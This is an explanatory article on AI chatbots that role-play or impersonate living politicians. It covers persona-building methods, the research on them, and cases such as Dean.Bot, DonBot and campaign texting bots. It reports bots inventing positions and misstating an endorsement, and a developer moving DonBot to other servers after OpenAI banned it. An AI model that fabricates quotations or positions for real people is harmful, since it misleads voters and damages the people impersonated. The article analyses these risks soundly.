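# When AI speaks as a living politician: role-play, impersonation and invented positions

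## What are the ways an AI can speak for a real politician?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train these models on large collections of writing, including speeches, interviews, news reports and parliamentary records. An assistant can therefore write about a serving politician or write as one, and it can produce plausible quotations that the politician never said. A voter may use an assistant to find out where a senator stands on a tax, and a student may use one to rehearse a debate against a party leader. Some politicians also want AI to speak for them. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) describes how Takahiro Anno, an independent who ran for governor of Tokyo, used an AI avatar that answered 8,600 questions from voters.

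*AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems that imitate humans, names four roles. The target is the person whom the system imitates. The interactor talks to the imitation, the spectator sees it without taking part, and the operator builds or runs the system. Much of the difficulty arises because the target and the spectator are usually absent when the interactor types a request.

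### One senator, one farm bill

Senator Vale is a fictional example. Two years ago she voted to cap crop-insurance subsidies for the largest farms, and she told a committee that "big operations can carry their own risk." The Senate is now considering a farm bill with a stricter cap, and Vale has not announced how she will vote. A user asks an assistant where she stands on the bill. Depending on how the user phrases the request, the answer could take any of these forms.

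| Output | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Sourced summary | "Senator Vale voted for a cap on subsidies to the largest farms two years ago and defended it in committee (links to the vote and the hearing). She has not announced a position on the current bill." |
| Labelled prediction | "Vale has not announced a position. Her earlier vote suggests that she will support the bill, but this is an inference." |
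| First-person role-play | "I've always said big operations can carry their own risk. I'll be voting yes." |
| Obvious parody | "I have consulted the cows. The cows are in favour. The pigs have retained counsel." |
| Realistic fake quotation | "'I can't support a bill that punishes farmers for growing,' Vale told reporters on Tuesday." |

The summary gives Vale's documented position, meaning a view that a reader can trace to her own statement, vote or published platform. It also reports a gap in her record, which is part of describing her accurately.

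The prediction rests on inference instead of evidence. Researchers produce such predictions in bulk. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave language models short descriptions of 710 members, added anonymised speeches about each proposal, and had the models vote for, vote against or abstain as each member. The models did better than always guessing the majority vote, though they rarely got abstentions right. The most useful detail in the description was the member's national party. A prediction about Vale may likewise be mostly a prediction about people in her party, and she may be the one who disagrees with them.

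In role-play, an assistant answers in the first person as someone else, for a user who knows it is an AI. The first person matters because it can obscure which statements the model has invented. The first sentence of the role-play answer is close to something Vale did say and the next is invented, but nothing in the answer marks the difference. Adding a hedge would not help, because "I'll probably vote yes" reads as Vale's own hesitation, not as the model's uncertainty about Vale.

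Parody, as in the cow example, also invents freely, but it imitates a person for comic or critical effect, and a reasonable audience would not take it as the person's own words. The fake quotation has no joke to show that it is invented, and its mention of a weekday and a group of reporters makes it sound like an account of a real event. It is a fabricated position, meaning a view or quotation credited to a real politician who never expressed it. This one contradicts Vale's record, but a quotation that matched her record would also be fabricated if she had not spoken on Tuesday. Impersonation means presenting such words as hers in a way that could make an audience believe she said them. A forgery in the form of realistic audio, images or video is usually called a deepfake.

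A careless summary that misstates which way Vale voted can hurt her far more than the pigs can, so the table should not be read as a scale from harmless to dangerous.

### How a model comes by a persona

A persona is a description of a person that a model has learned or been given, and that it uses to answer as that person. The earliest part of a persona comes from training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that in the first phase, pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue, and that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires having a model of him. A second phase, post-training, refines one default character, the helpful Assistant that users ordinarily meet. Someone who asks for Senator Vale is asking the model to play a different one of the characters it can produce.

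*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) argues that it is inappropriate to ascribe beliefs or goals to a dialogue agent, although a character it plays convincingly can appear to have them. On that view, when a chatbot playing a senator writes "I'll be voting yes", the statement expresses neither the software's intention nor the senator's.

Models learn more about some politicians than others from pre-training. A former president has left millions of words online and a first-term legislator perhaps a few thousand, and the material stops at whatever date the developer stopped collecting it. Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewSim*, tested these methods using interview transcripts from 1,000 public figures, including actors and athletes as well as people in public service. When they widened a trial from 100 people with very long interview records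 to all 1,000, the rate at which answers contradicted the facts about a person rose by roughly 27 to 40 per cent.

Another way is to give a model a biography of the politician. An operator can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, or in the message that follows. The biography can be short. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT that it was "an expert at mimicking different persons in debates", gave it the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article and a question from the BBC programme *Question Time*, and asked for about 200 words in a conversational tone. They also told it not to name the person or introduce itself. Raters judged about half of the resulting answers to differ in content from what the real panellist had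 said. This is unsurprising, since an opening paragraph typically lists offices and party and contains few opinions. Li and colleagues found that adding a Wikipedia profile made almost no difference. Under one of their three automated judges, 19.9 per cent of answers contradicted the facts when the model had only a name, and 20.1 per cent when it also had the profile.

Retrieval does more. The operator stores a collection of documents, and for each new question the software finds the passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. For an official Vale chatbot, the collection might be her platform, her votes and her floor speeches. When Li and colleagues supplied the 100 past interview answers most similar to each question, the contradiction rate found by the same judge fell to 14.9 per cent. Supplying a thousand past answers in date order lowered it to 12.4 per cent. (The other two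 judges gave lower rates throughout, and one of them found only a small improvement.) Relevance mattered as well as volume, since 100 answers picked at random helped less than the 100 most similar ones. However, the search returns passages even when the collection holds nothing on the subject, and the model can then write a fluent answer on crop insurance from a speech about school lunches.

An operator can also train the model further on a politician's own words (fine-tuning). In *InterviewSim*, Li and colleagues compared this with prompting, using a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They either put 100 of a person's past answers in the prompt or fine-tuned a separate version for each person. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the person's personality, as a judge inferred it from the answers (77.8 per cent against 74.8), but contradicted the facts more often (16.6 per cent against 13.8). Li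 and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures how someone communicates but not what they know. This slightly overstates the result, because the fine-tuned versions also did better on multiple-choice questions about the person, and a larger model might retain more. But the warning holds for free-form answers, which are what a role-playing assistant produces.

Research on political speech also suggests that sounding right is easier for a model than getting the facts right. *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025) fine-tuned five models on speeches from a collection of nearly 448,000 made in the UK Parliament, then measured how close each generated speech was to the average of a party's real speeches. Four of the five models moved closer. The study did not check the speeches against parliamentary records, so a generated Labour speech could score well while praising a vote that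 never took place. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) trained personas on transcripts of real council, school board and appeal court meetings, with labels for actions such as proposing a motion. Human evaluators often found the simulated excerpts hard to tell from real ones. *IMPersona* (2025), which studied how well models pass for particular individuals, used examples or fine-tuning for style and a separate retrieval system for memories.

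The last layer is a cloned voice or an animated face. It turns finished text into sound or video, so it does nothing to make the text accurate. It can still be used honestly. Panagopoulou gives the example of Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, who used a clone of his own voice to deliver speeches from prison.

Of these layers, only the documents in the prompt, whether retrieved or pasted in, tie an answer to the record in a way that a reader can check. Pre-training and fine-tuning may both supply true facts about Vale, but without a source to cite. The voice and face add only style. Having more information about a person does not guarantee a better likeness either. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* summarises research in which chatbots with extensive information about individuals predicted their answers only slightly better than a generic persona did.

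### Four facts about a request

The wording of an output only partly determines how it speaks for a politician. The sentence "I'll be voting yes" could appear on Vale's own website, in a classroom exercise or in a text message from her opponent. Four facts distinguish these cases: whether the politician agreed, whether the audience knows it is dealing with a machine, whether someone can copy the text without its label, and whether the text asserts a view on a live issue.

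An imitation is authorised if the politician made it or agreed to it, but agreement can be partial. Olteanu and colleagues distinguish control over whether a simulation exists from control over what it reproduces, what people use it for and who may talk to it, and the person simulated may have the first without the others. In *Illusions of Control*, a law article on consumer digital replicas, Binker Cosen (2026) observes that a replica can speak in ways attributable to a person while the platform hosting it increasingly holds the controls. Vale might approve a chatbot in January and never see the sentence it generates about her vote in June. Her consent to the persona is therefore weaker than her consent to a press release, which she can read before it goes out.

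Whether an AI speaking as a politician deceives anyone depends on what the audience knows. A user who asks the AI to play a senator is told nothing false when it does. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls such speech "performative assertions", a term that Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* applies to playing devil's advocate or another character. Both parties must understand that it is a performance. Where they might not, an operator can add a disclosure that the content is AI-made or that the audience is talking to a machine.

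Disclosures get lost when people share only part of a text. Herbold and colleagues point out that people commonly share excerpts of political statements on social networks, which makes generated statements easy to spread. The sourced summary holds up fairly well because the sentence itself mentions the vote and the hearing. The prediction loses its caveat if someone crops the final clause. The role-play answer holds up worst because its label was never in the text, only in the user's request and the surrounding chat window. Someone who sees a screenshot of the reply alone sees a fabricated quotation, even though nobody has altered a word. An assistant could put the label in the text by writing "a simulated Vale might answer that she will vote yes", though this would somewhat weaken the illusion the user asked for.

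Role-play carries more risk when it touches live issues. Little is at stake if an AI playing Vale explains how a committee hearing works, but if it announces her vote on a pending bill, voters, donors and colleagues could act on it. Vale may also have kept quiet on purpose, perhaps to win a concession on dairy prices before she commits herself, in which case the AI takes a public position for her when she had chosen not to take one.

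### Why a living officeholder is a special case

Much of this would matter less if the AI were speaking as Lady Macbeth, who has no views outside the play, or as Abraham Lincoln. A bad imitation of Lincoln can mislead schoolchildren, but his record is closed. Vale's record is still growing, so a persona that was accurate in March can be wrong by June. Li and colleagues included this problem in their test by making each persona from the oldest 80 per cent of a person's interviews and evaluating it on the most recent 20 per cent.

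False words can also hurt a living person. Vale can lose an alliance, a donor or her seat because of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their study gain nothing directly from it and may bear the consequences of an inaccurate simulation, so they withheld the names, the transcripts and the trained models. Unlike Lincoln, Vale can also refuse permission, demand a correction or complain that the imitation makes her sound like a fool.

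But an officeholder arguably needs less protection than a private citizen. She has a press office and a public platform, and citizens have every right to argue with her, mock her and guess at her motives. In *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people*, which considers living, recently dead and historical people together, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) allow for this difference. They would judge each use by its harm and proportionality, and give permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access different weight in different settings. On this view, Vale's office strengthens the case for letting people discuss and satirise her without asking first. It does much less to justify the fake quotation, which adds nothing to a discussion of what she has done.

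A senator's words also carry unusual force, because announcing how she will vote is an act that other senators plan around. If she is also on a ballot, a correction of words falsely attributed to her has to reach voters before the polls close, because those who learn the truth later cannot vote again. The false statement then harms them as well as her.

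## How have campaigns used chatbots that speak as the candidate?

A candidate chatbot is a public program that answers voters in the voice of a candidate or officeholder, by text, speech or avatar. Early American ones could hardly hold a conversation. Asa Hutchinson, a former governor of Arkansas who sought the 2024 Republican presidential nomination, released one, as did a group backing Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami. A start-up called Delphi made bots that imitated two dozen presidential candidates. According to The Washington Post's *Silicon Valley insiders are trying to unseat Biden with help from AI*, these bots appeared to use answers written in advance. Such answers were dull, but someone could read every one before a voter heard it. A bot built on a large language model composes its answers as questions arrive, so nobody can approve them all beforehand.

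### Dean.Bot

In January 2024 Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, was challenging President Joe Biden for the Democratic nomination and had staked his campaign on New Hampshire. About a week before that state's primary, a group of his supporters called We Deserve Better launched Dean.Bot, a website where voters could talk to an imitation of him. The group was a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums to support a candidate but may not coordinate that spending with the candidate's campaign. Its founders, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, were Silicon Valley entrepreneurs new to politics, and they hired Delphi to build the bot. The team gave the software about 236,000 words of Phillips speaking in podcasts, interviews and speeches. The bot ran on the model behind ChatGPT and open-source software. Cuenco (2024), writing in *UnHerd*, calls it the first candidate bot with which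 a voter could have a free-flowing conversation in real time.

Visitors had to accept a notice before they could press "start call". The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better* prints the notice in full. In it, the makers introduced "an AI voice bot of Congressman Dean Phillips" and called it a "fun educational tool". They warned that it might say things that were wrong or "shouldn't be said", and advised callers to take its answers with a grain of salt. The bot would also acknowledge being an AI if a caller asked. This disclosure was fairly thorough, but the makers did not identify themselves in the notice or mention whether Phillips had approved the bot.

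*The New Republic*'s writer asked the bot whether diversity, equity and inclusion programmes do more harm than good. The bot called them "essential for creating environments where everyone has a chance to succeed" and said that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks "when done right". The subject had become awkward for Phillips. That week the words "Diversity, Equity and Inclusion" had disappeared from a heading on his campaign website, around the time that Bill Ackman, a hedge fund manager who opposes such programmes, gave the super PAC $1 million. Both men denied that Ackman had asked for the change, and the campaign said its policy had not changed. Phillips had answered much the same question from *The New York Times* with a prepared statement. He said that he supported diversity, equity and inclusion, naming each separately, and complained that the media would rather litigate slogans than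 discuss proposals.

The writer preferred the bot's answer, which may have been a fair guess from things Phillips had said before. But the bot defended the programmes in his voice while he was steering the conversation away from the label. His platform was also changing. The Federal Election Commission's *MUR 8206* (2025), a file on a complaint about the super PAC, notes that he had announced his support for Medicare for All, a proposal for national health insurance, only on 20 December. A bot built from a candidate's past interviews can easily keep defending positions the candidate has since changed.

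Dean.Bot lasted a few days. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did not allow campaigns to use its tools, and when The Washington Post asked about this, Krisiloff told Delphi to remove ChatGPT and rely on the open-source models. Late on Friday 19 January, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi switched the bot off. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that the developer had been "knowingly violating" rules that "disallow political campaigning, or impersonating an individual without consent". Delphi said it had misread the rules, apologised to OpenAI and the super PAC, and then banned political organisations from its own platform. The day before the primary, the site displayed the message "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!" Phillips won about 20 per cent of the vote and left the race in March.

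### Had Phillips agreed?

The name, the voice and the flattering purpose all suggested a campaign product, and the people behind the bot had been close to the campaign. Matt Krisiloff and his brother Scott had volunteered their technical expertise to it. The Federal Election Commission's file repeats a report in *Rolling Stone* that they left the campaign leadership's group chat on 21 November 2023 and formed the super PAC a day later. But a supporters' group is not the candidate, however friendly the two may be. (The Commission dismissed the complaint, which concerned a television advertisement and not the bot.)

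Dean.Bot seems to have been made without Phillips's approval. The best evidence comes from Delphi, whose co-founder Dara Ladjevardian told The Washington Post that the company had not realised that the super PAC was working independently of the candidate and had not asked for his approval, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. At an event on AI that week, Phillips said that he favoured campaigns and PACs using the technology, with guardrails, and that "demonstrating the good uses of it" would make people less afraid. But supporting AI in campaigns does not amount to agreeing to a particular bot that speaks in his voice. His campaign did not respond when Spectrum News emailed for comment.

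Campaign finance law made consent harder to get. The Federal Election Commission treats an outside group's spending on a message as a contribution to the candidate if the message meets certain content standards and the two sides have worked together on it, for instance through a "substantial discussion" of the candidate's plans. A super PAC may not make such contributions. The rules are looser for material from public sources, such as a candidate's speeches. Supporters can therefore build a persona from the public record at little legal risk, but asking the candidate to check its answers might count as coordination. OpenAI required the candidate's permission, while election law gave the super PAC a reason not to ask for it. If the Phillips campaign had built the bot itself, consent would not have been an issue, but OpenAI's ban on campaigning would still have applied.

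Colin Delany, a campaign technology specialist, thought the builders had also misjudged what Phillips needed. In *Don’t Mock that Dean Phillips AI Chatbot. Learn From It*, published in Campaigns & Elections, he grants that a talking chatbot might help people with impaired vision who cannot use a text one. But voters could already read Phillips's positions on his website. The candidate's problem was that few of them were paying attention, and the headlines about the ban overshadowed any good publicity from the launch.

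### Politicians who made their own

Some politicians have commissioned AI imitations of themselves. Jason Palmer, another little-known challenger to Biden, used AI avatars extensively and won the Democratic contest in American Samoa in March 2024, beating Biden by 51 votes to 40. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025) lists his win among the firsts of that election cycle. With so few voters, a few phone calls could have changed the result, so it is poor evidence that avatars win elections. Schneier on Security also reports that campaigns sometimes used such tactics as publicity stunts.

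Takahiro Anno's avatar had a much larger audience. It gave 8,600 answers, so many that Anno could hardly have approved each one himself. Thousands of people thought it worth asking a machine what a minor candidate would do. Anno finished fifth of 56 candidates in the 2024 race for governor of Tokyo, a creditable result for a newcomer, but nobody can separate the effect of the avatar's answers from the effect of the publicity it brought him.

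In 2025 Mark Sewards, a Labour MP in Leeds, launched a bot for ordinary constituency work that answered constituents in an imitation of his voice. The reception was cool, and critics objected that people who contact their MP want to reach the MP. This objection is stronger for constituency work than for a campaign. A voter who asks about a candidate's tax plan wants information, and can look it up elsewhere if the answer seems odd. A constituent with a housing or immigration problem usually wants someone to act, for example by writing to the council or chasing a government office. A bot can pass the message to staff, but if it answers as the MP, the constituent may think the MP has heard the case and given a view on it.

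### A caller that did not claim to be the candidate

In December 2023, the campaign of Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, instead used an AI telephone caller named Ashley, from the start-up Civox, according to Particle.news' *Pennsylvania Congressional Candidate Uses AI Chatbot for Voter Outreach*. Ashley held two-way conversations about Daniels's policies and made thousands of calls to likely primary voters, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use* (2023) reports. It could speak more than 20 languages. A spokesperson for Daniels told iNFOnews that some people talked with it at length, while many gave one-word answers, as they might to a bank's automated line. Daniels lost the primary.

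Ashley spoke on Daniels's behalf, as a phone-bank volunteer would, rather than as Daniels herself. If Ashley misstated Daniels's position on taxes, Daniels could correct the mistake as she would a campaign worker's, without seeming to contradict herself. A caller who heard the same mistake from Dean.Bot would have heard it in the first person and in Phillips's own voice. Daniels gave up very little by using a separate character, since voters could still ask what they liked, in their own language, and get an immediate answer.

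### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

By the 2026 congressional elections, several companies were selling campaigns chatbots that could speak as the candidate, mostly by text message. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (July 2026) describes platforms that train bots "to sound like political candidates" and converse with thousands of potential voters at once. One of them, Akillion, lets customers run their own language models. Its chief executive, Aaron Sheeks, said many of his current clients were running for office and could have "a trained AI employee" answer questions on police reform, education or taxes.

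A second company, Convos, launched in 2025 under the name PubSent. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains that Convos trains an agent on the biographies, platforms, policies and event details that a campaign provides. Convos advises clients to replace the long fundraising text with an opening message that introduces the sender in one sentence and then asks a question. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, told NPR that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when the recipient replies. Tom Carroll, the chief executive of Convos, said that the bot answers within 30 seconds and in any language. Voters can keep texting the same number until the campaign ends. Convos worked with ten campaigns in its first year and aimed for more than a hundred in 2026. By July it had signed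 up about half that number.

The largest figures in NPR's report come from a third firm, Vector Political. Marty Santalucia, a partner there, said it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. He said that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, that 10 to 20 per cent of those go on to exchange ten or more texts, and that some people talk to the agent for hours. If every text had gone to a different person, 125,000 to 250,000 people would have replied, which is several times the number of conversations. Santalucia may be counting only the longer exchanges, which would number between 12,500 and 50,000, or many people may have received several texts. Either way, the company had roughly one conversation for every hundred texts it sent.

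A texting campaign in Wisconsin had a far lower response rate than Vector Political's. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. More than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000 responded, or slightly under 1 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The two companies may count responses differently, and they were texting different people. Taylor won easily, so the text conversations are unlikely to have decided the election.

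The Wisconsin bot introduced itself as "a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions" rather than as Taylor, which puts it closer to Ashley than to Dean.Bot. Like Dean.Bot, however, it was built by an outside group to help a candidate who did not run it. Taylor's spokesperson said that the campaign could not control outside groups' activity and urged voters to examine the candidates independently. The campaign could distance itself from the bot fairly easily because the bot had never used "I" to mean Taylor.

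Candidates with doubts about AI have bought these services too. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block new data centres that local people did not support. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published in October 2026. He called the decision probably the most complicated of his campaign, but he wanted people to feel "seen and listened to" and thought the bots could help.

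Most of the candidates named so far are Democrats, but experts told NPR that Republicans have taken up AI faster. Wilson said this is because Democrats are more troubled by the main arguments against AI, which are its environmental footprint and its effect on workers and unions. The named cases may also be unrepresentative. Companies that sell AI texting told NPR that their clients prefer not to go public, partly to protect their methods and partly, Santalucia admitted, because it is "very muddy" how the public will judge the tool. Candidates who talk to reporters about their bots are probably more comfortable with disclosure than those who don't.

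### What voters are told and who checks the answers

That reluctance goes against the companies' own advice. Andrew Missey, the Convos co-founder who runs its technology, told Campaigns & Elections that the company encourages campaigns to reveal the AI agent in the first text but leaves the decision to them. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. Elsewhere, a voter may begin with a text that a person wrote and continue with a machine, on the same number and in the same tone. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland voter who receives up to five political messages a day, told NPR that she has "no idea who's on the other side".

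People in the industry disagree about whether telling voters that they are texting an AI makes the bot less effective. Missey said that, anecdotally, some voters ask more questions and have longer conversations when they know. This is plausible, because people may ask a machine a blunt question that they would not ask a volunteer. Josh Justice, the chief executive of the texting company Peerly, thinks that campaigns should reveal the bot immediately, but that a disclaimer "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing", which was to connect with voters person to person. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Peerly's business is texting by people. If Missey is right, a campaign loses little by being open and has no good excuse for hiding the bot. The argument for disclosure is even stronger if Justice is right, because the bot then works partly by being mistaken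 for a person.

Even a clear label on a bot that sounds like the candidate may omit what a voter most needs to know, whether the candidate has agreed to stand by the bot's words. A voter who reads "You are texting an AI assistant" learns only that a machine wrote them. Dean.Bot's makers told callers to treat its answers with caution, which in practice left callers to check the answers themselves.

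None of the executives whom NPR interviewed described a person approving replies before they go out, which would be hard to do across thousands of conversations at 30 seconds a reply. Someone has to check either the material the campaign gives the bot beforehand or the transcripts afterward. Convos relies on controlling the material. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that its system draws only on data from Defend Our Courts, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, which create new content. That should reduce the number of invented positions but cannot rule them out, because a voter will sooner or later ask about something the campaign's documents do not cover. The safe reply is then that the candidate has taken no position, but a bot trained to keep the conversation going or to sound like a politician may invent one.

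The choice of documents also determines what the bot leaves out. According to Deseret News, Convos trains its models entirely on a candidate's website, past remarks or favourite talking points. For Taylor it used her voting history, her policy positions and details of the election that voters had asked about. A bot trained on such material can be accurate in every sentence and still never mention the vote that the candidate most regrets. Voters expect such omissions in a leaflet, but may be less prepared for them in a conversation where they choose the questions and seem to get straight answers.

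### The case for these bots and the replies to it

The companies' main argument is that chatbots widen access, since no candidate can talk to everyone and most voters never meet one. Carroll calls the bot "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". It can answer repeated questions at any hour, in the voter's own language. Voters who do not get answers from a campaign may well ask a general assistant, which can give worse ones. In 2024 Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, asked ChatGPT which candidate would suit a "MAGA Republican", he told Deseret News. The chatbot's choice rested on an endorsement that Donald Trump had never made. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a campaign is still the best source on what its candidate has promised, and it has good reason to get its own endorsements right.

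Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win organises and raises funds for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweigh these benefits. A bot may give false information, and people can lead it "to say some pretty horrific things", which is worse "in the voice of the candidate". An opponent's staff could coax a bot into saying something offensive and publish a screenshot. The candidate would then have to explain that her official bot had said something she did not believe, and voters could fairly doubt anything else it had told them.

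Rifkin's objection applies mainly to bots that speak as the candidate. A bot that calls itself the campaign's assistant, as Ashley did in 2023 and the Wisconsin bot did in 2026, can offer nearly everything Carroll lists (speed, languages, patience, long hours) just as well. Speaking as the candidate adds warmth and perhaps novelty. Delany allows that some people might feel more connected to a candidate after a virtual conversation, though he suspects that knowing it is artificial would hinder this. That is a small gain for a campaign to weigh against the risk that the bot, speaking as the candidate, will announce a policy she has never considered.

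Another argument for these chatbots is fairness, since they could help candidates with less money compete. A Senate incumbent can pay for staff, advertising and a phone bank, while someone in Parsi's position has to choose between them. Deseret News says AI may help candidates with smaller budgets reach more people, and Schneier on Security predicts that it will make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats, who also gain attention by using it. The record so far supports this only in part. Anno and Palmer were outsiders, but the super PAC behind Dean.Bot had raised $4 million, and Defend Our Courts had earlier raised $5 million for judicial races in Pennsylvania. Incumbents can also use inexpensive chatbots, and they can afford to send more of the opening texts. A chatbot lets a poor candidate answer everyone who writes, which is useful, but it does not necessarily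 help them gain ground on a rich opponent.

Jessica Alter, who chairs Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that text messages are the right place for these chatbots. She told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Only about 1% of the people texted in Wisconsin replied to the bot, which gives her view some support.

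Vendors present the bots as a way for campaigns to listen to voters. "We're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before," Santalucia told NPR. The bots record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use the results to shape later messages. A candidate who learns from ten thousand conversations that people are worried about a hospital closure may also act on it. But the bots store voters' fears in a database, and voters may have been franker because the messages sounded like the candidate. They have no way of knowing whether the candidate will read their replies.

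These conversations are also private. When a candidate makes a promise in a speech, reporters and opponents can compare it with last week's, but a bot's promise reaches only one voter. If the bot tells a farmer one thing about water rights and a suburban gardener another, probably neither will find out, and the campaign may not notice unless someone checks the transcripts for contradictions. Dietram Scheufele, who studies communication and technology at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Wisconsin Public Radio that spreading misinformation was always possible, but that doing it at scale and responding to events almost in real time was very difficult before AI. Campaigns could partly address these concerns by publishing their bots' transcripts with voters' details removed.

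Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, was more concerned about what voters would get used to. When Dean.Bot appeared, he told The Washington Post that a disclaimer was not enough, and that from AI candidates chatting with voters it was "a short step to bots used by political opponents to fool voters". A voter who has already had a pleasant exchange with an official imitation has less reason to be suspicious of the next one, although opponents could build such bots whether or not candidates had made their own. By October of the same year, two long-shot challengers to Representative Don Beyer of Virginia had put an AI avatar in his place after he declined to take part in a debate.

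## What happens when someone else puts words in a politician's mouth?

Don Beyer, a Democrat who had won nearly three-quarters of the vote in 2022, appeared at a forum with his challengers in September 2024 but declined a further debate on 17 October. In response, Bentley Hensel, a software engineer running for his seat in Congress as an independent, built a chatbot called DonBot to take his place, without his permission. David Kennedy, another independent, agreed to debate it. Reuters' *Virginia congressional candidate creates AI chatbot as debate stand-in for incumbent* calls DonBot the modern equivalent of an empty chair on the stage, but a chatbot, unlike an empty chair, can get things wrong.

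### A stand-in for an absent candidate

Hensel based the bot on Beyer's official websites, his press releases and Federal Election Commission data, and used an OpenAI model to turn them into answers. When Reuters tried the bot, it generally answered policy questions plainly and often cited Beyer's website. It said the United States should not bomb Nebraska, and noted that it was inferring Beyer's view rather than quoting him. It also refused to endorse Donald Trump, but said it had not officially endorsed anyone for president, although Beyer had endorsed Kamala Harris.

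Perhaps none of Hensel's documents mentioned the endorsement. If so, DonBot could truthfully have answered, "these documents record no endorsement." But because it spoke as Beyer, it presented a gap in its files as a claim about what he had done. A Democrat who believed it might have wondered why he was withholding support from his party's nominee a month before the election. The bot had labeled its answer about Nebraska as an inference, although a mistake there would have misled nobody, but it gave no such warning about the endorsement.

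Voters never saw the version that Reuters tested. OpenAI banned Hensel's accounts and DonBot went offline on 9 October, according to WUSA9's *Virginia candidate created AI bot of incumbent Beyer to debate him* (2024). Hensel rewrote it to run on servers belonging to Cloudflare, an internet company. In a forum post, *Use of Cloudflare AI for Political Campaigns*, he asked whether Cloudflare would object and linked to his source code, which anyone could copy. He concluded that "you cannot regulate the models," according to Pope's *"DonBot" brings AI to this year's political cycle in Virginia* (2024).

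WUSA9's *AI 'Don Bot' debates opponent in Virginia's 8th District* compared the rebuilt bot's answers with Beyer's websites and found that it covered his stances on foreign policy and gun violence well. For instance, it supported a ban on assault weapons, and Beyer had sponsored one. Its answer on Medicare for All became incoherent and trailed off, and it then started again with a message about carbon capture dividends. At the end, Kennedy told the bot that its performance had been shaky at times.

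Hensel defended the bot by arguing that voters deserved to hear from every candidate. "If he doesn't want to be there his policies can," he said of Beyer. He had tried to be unbiased, and when someone asked the bot whether to vote for Hensel, it recommended Beyer. He and Kennedy admitted that they also wanted attention, which is understandable given that each had raised less than $20,000. They were also open about using AI. Scott, in *AI in Elections*, notes that DonBot did not imitate Beyer's voice and that viewers knew very well it was AI. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, had told Reuters that the makers needed to make clear that the bot was AI and that it relied on the candidate's own words. The second condition is harder to meet, since a model that paraphrases and infers soon departs from what the candidate said.

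Gizmodo's *Congressman Refuses to Debate, so His Opponent Is Using an AI Stand-In* raises the objection that some voters may still believe that an error-prone bot genuinely represents the candidate. Beyer's campaign also worried about misinformation, and pointed out that he had already taken part in two debates. Another problem is that Hensel controlled the bot. He chose its documents, ran its software and debated it before a moderator who had recently joined his campaign, as he disclosed beforehand. When DonBot became incoherent on Medicare for All, only Beyer's side of the argument suffered, whether or not Hensel intended it. A page of links would have been enough for voters who only wanted to know Beyer's policies, but a debate is supposed to show how candidates respond to a challenge, and press releases cannot show that.

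### Characters for play and for analysis

Many people build imitations of politicians just to talk to them. The Washington Post's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* reports that Character.AI, a site for chatting with real and fictional characters, opened to the public in September 2022 with an imitation of Donald Trump and let users create their own characters. The News International lists Vladimir Putin among the characters there. Users had made 18 million chatbots by 2025, according to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026). Axios' *Character.ai bets on making AI chat fun* (2023) mentions humorous banter and debate practice among their uses.

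Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied the opening messages of 2.1 million of these characters. They observe that earlier social media bots largely operated in secret or for political ends, whereas people on Character.AI make bots openly and often for fun. Creators may write up to 32,000 characters of text defining a persona, but only 4 per cent of the bots had any such definition, and only a third had even the shorter "long description". These figures cover characters of every kind. If the politicians are typical, a user-made Putin bot is based on little more than a name, a greeting and what the model learned in training, which is far less than Hensel gave DonBot.

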